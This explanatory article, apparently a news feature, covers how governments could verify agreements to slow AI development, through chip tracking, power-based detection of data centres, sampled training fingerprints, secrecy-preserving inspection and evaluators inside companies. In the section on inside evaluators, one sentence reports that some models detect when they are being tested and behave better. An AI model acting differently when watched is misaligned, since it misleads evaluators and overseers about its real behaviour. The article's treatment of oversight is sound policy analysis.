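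Governments that wanted to slow AI development together would still need ways to check on each other. The researcher Akash Wasil and colleagues listed ten in 2024. Some, such as satellite images, customs records and tips from insiders, need no permission from the other side. Others require access to data centres, chip factories or AI companies. The rest use mechanisms in the chips to track their location or what they are being used for.

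Chips are a good place to start inspections because training the largest models takes tens of thousands of them, and very few factories can make the most advanced ones. An inspector could record each chip when it leaves the factory and later check that it is where its owner says it is. This would work less well in China, which is building its own chip industry. Smuggling also makes the records less reliable, and American officials were already looking into alleged smuggling of advanced AI chips before the Shenzhen summit.

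A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Chinese organisations have been able to rent computing power in data centres abroad without buying the restricted chips, and the American rule of 16 November aimed at this kind of remote access. Any agreement between governments would have the same problem, so the chips' owners would have to keep records of their customers.

Large data centres are hard to hide. An advanced chip and its share of the cooling use roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellites can detect such a site, and the power company knows about it. But if a developer spread the same chips over 20 sites, each would need only 7 megawatts and would look like an ordinary commercial data centre. Training across many sites is slower and harder, though developers are getting better at it.

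### Checking what the chips are doing

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to tell whether a data centre was training a dangerous model or only answering customers' questions. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was working on, and the developer would keep a record of how the model was trained. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, then repeat short stretches of the recorded training to check whether the results matched the fingerprints.

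The sample doesn't need to be large. Suppose a developer secretly uses 1 percent of its chips for forbidden training, and that inspecting any one of those chips would reveal it. If inspectors choose 300 chips at random, the chance that they miss all the chips used for forbidden training is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. They would catch the developer about 95 percent of the time, whether it owned 100,000 chips or a million. But this sampling can't detect forbidden work on chips that the inspectors don't know about.

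Ordinary chips do not yet keep such records in a form that rivals would trust, and a chip's owner might be able to tamper with the records. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because a model spends much of this training producing answers, as it would for customers. A rule that limited only traditional training could miss much of the progress.

Inspections also have to protect secrets, as they did in arms control. An inspector who can copy a model could give it to a rival, so researchers have proposed equipment that would show inspectors only whether a rule had been broken. Both sides would have to trust that equipment, and neither would want the other to build it alone.

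### Inspectors inside companies

Evaluators who work inside a company can see what satellites and chip records can't show, such as unreleased systems and the tests those systems failed. They can also talk to the staff. Anthropic and OpenAI promised this kind of access in September.

The value of outside evaluation depends on details that a pledge can leave unspecified. A company that chooses its own evaluators, limits what they may publish or can dismiss them at any time has a good deal of control over what outsiders learn. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. The September pledges came from two American companies, so they can't reassure either company about a Chinese competitor, or reassure China about the American government.

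Some promises are almost impossible to check at present. A few researchers can work out on a whiteboard how to train a model with half the computing power, and counting chips would not reveal it. The understanding on military AI is no easier to check, because a software change could remove the human from a decision in seconds. Even if a human stays in charge, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, warned in VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

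How quickly inspectors detect violations also matters. Even if they checked every data centre perfectly, a developer could work in secret for almost three months between quarterly visits. That is more than 40 percent of the seven-month gap that Epoch AI estimated between American and Chinese models.
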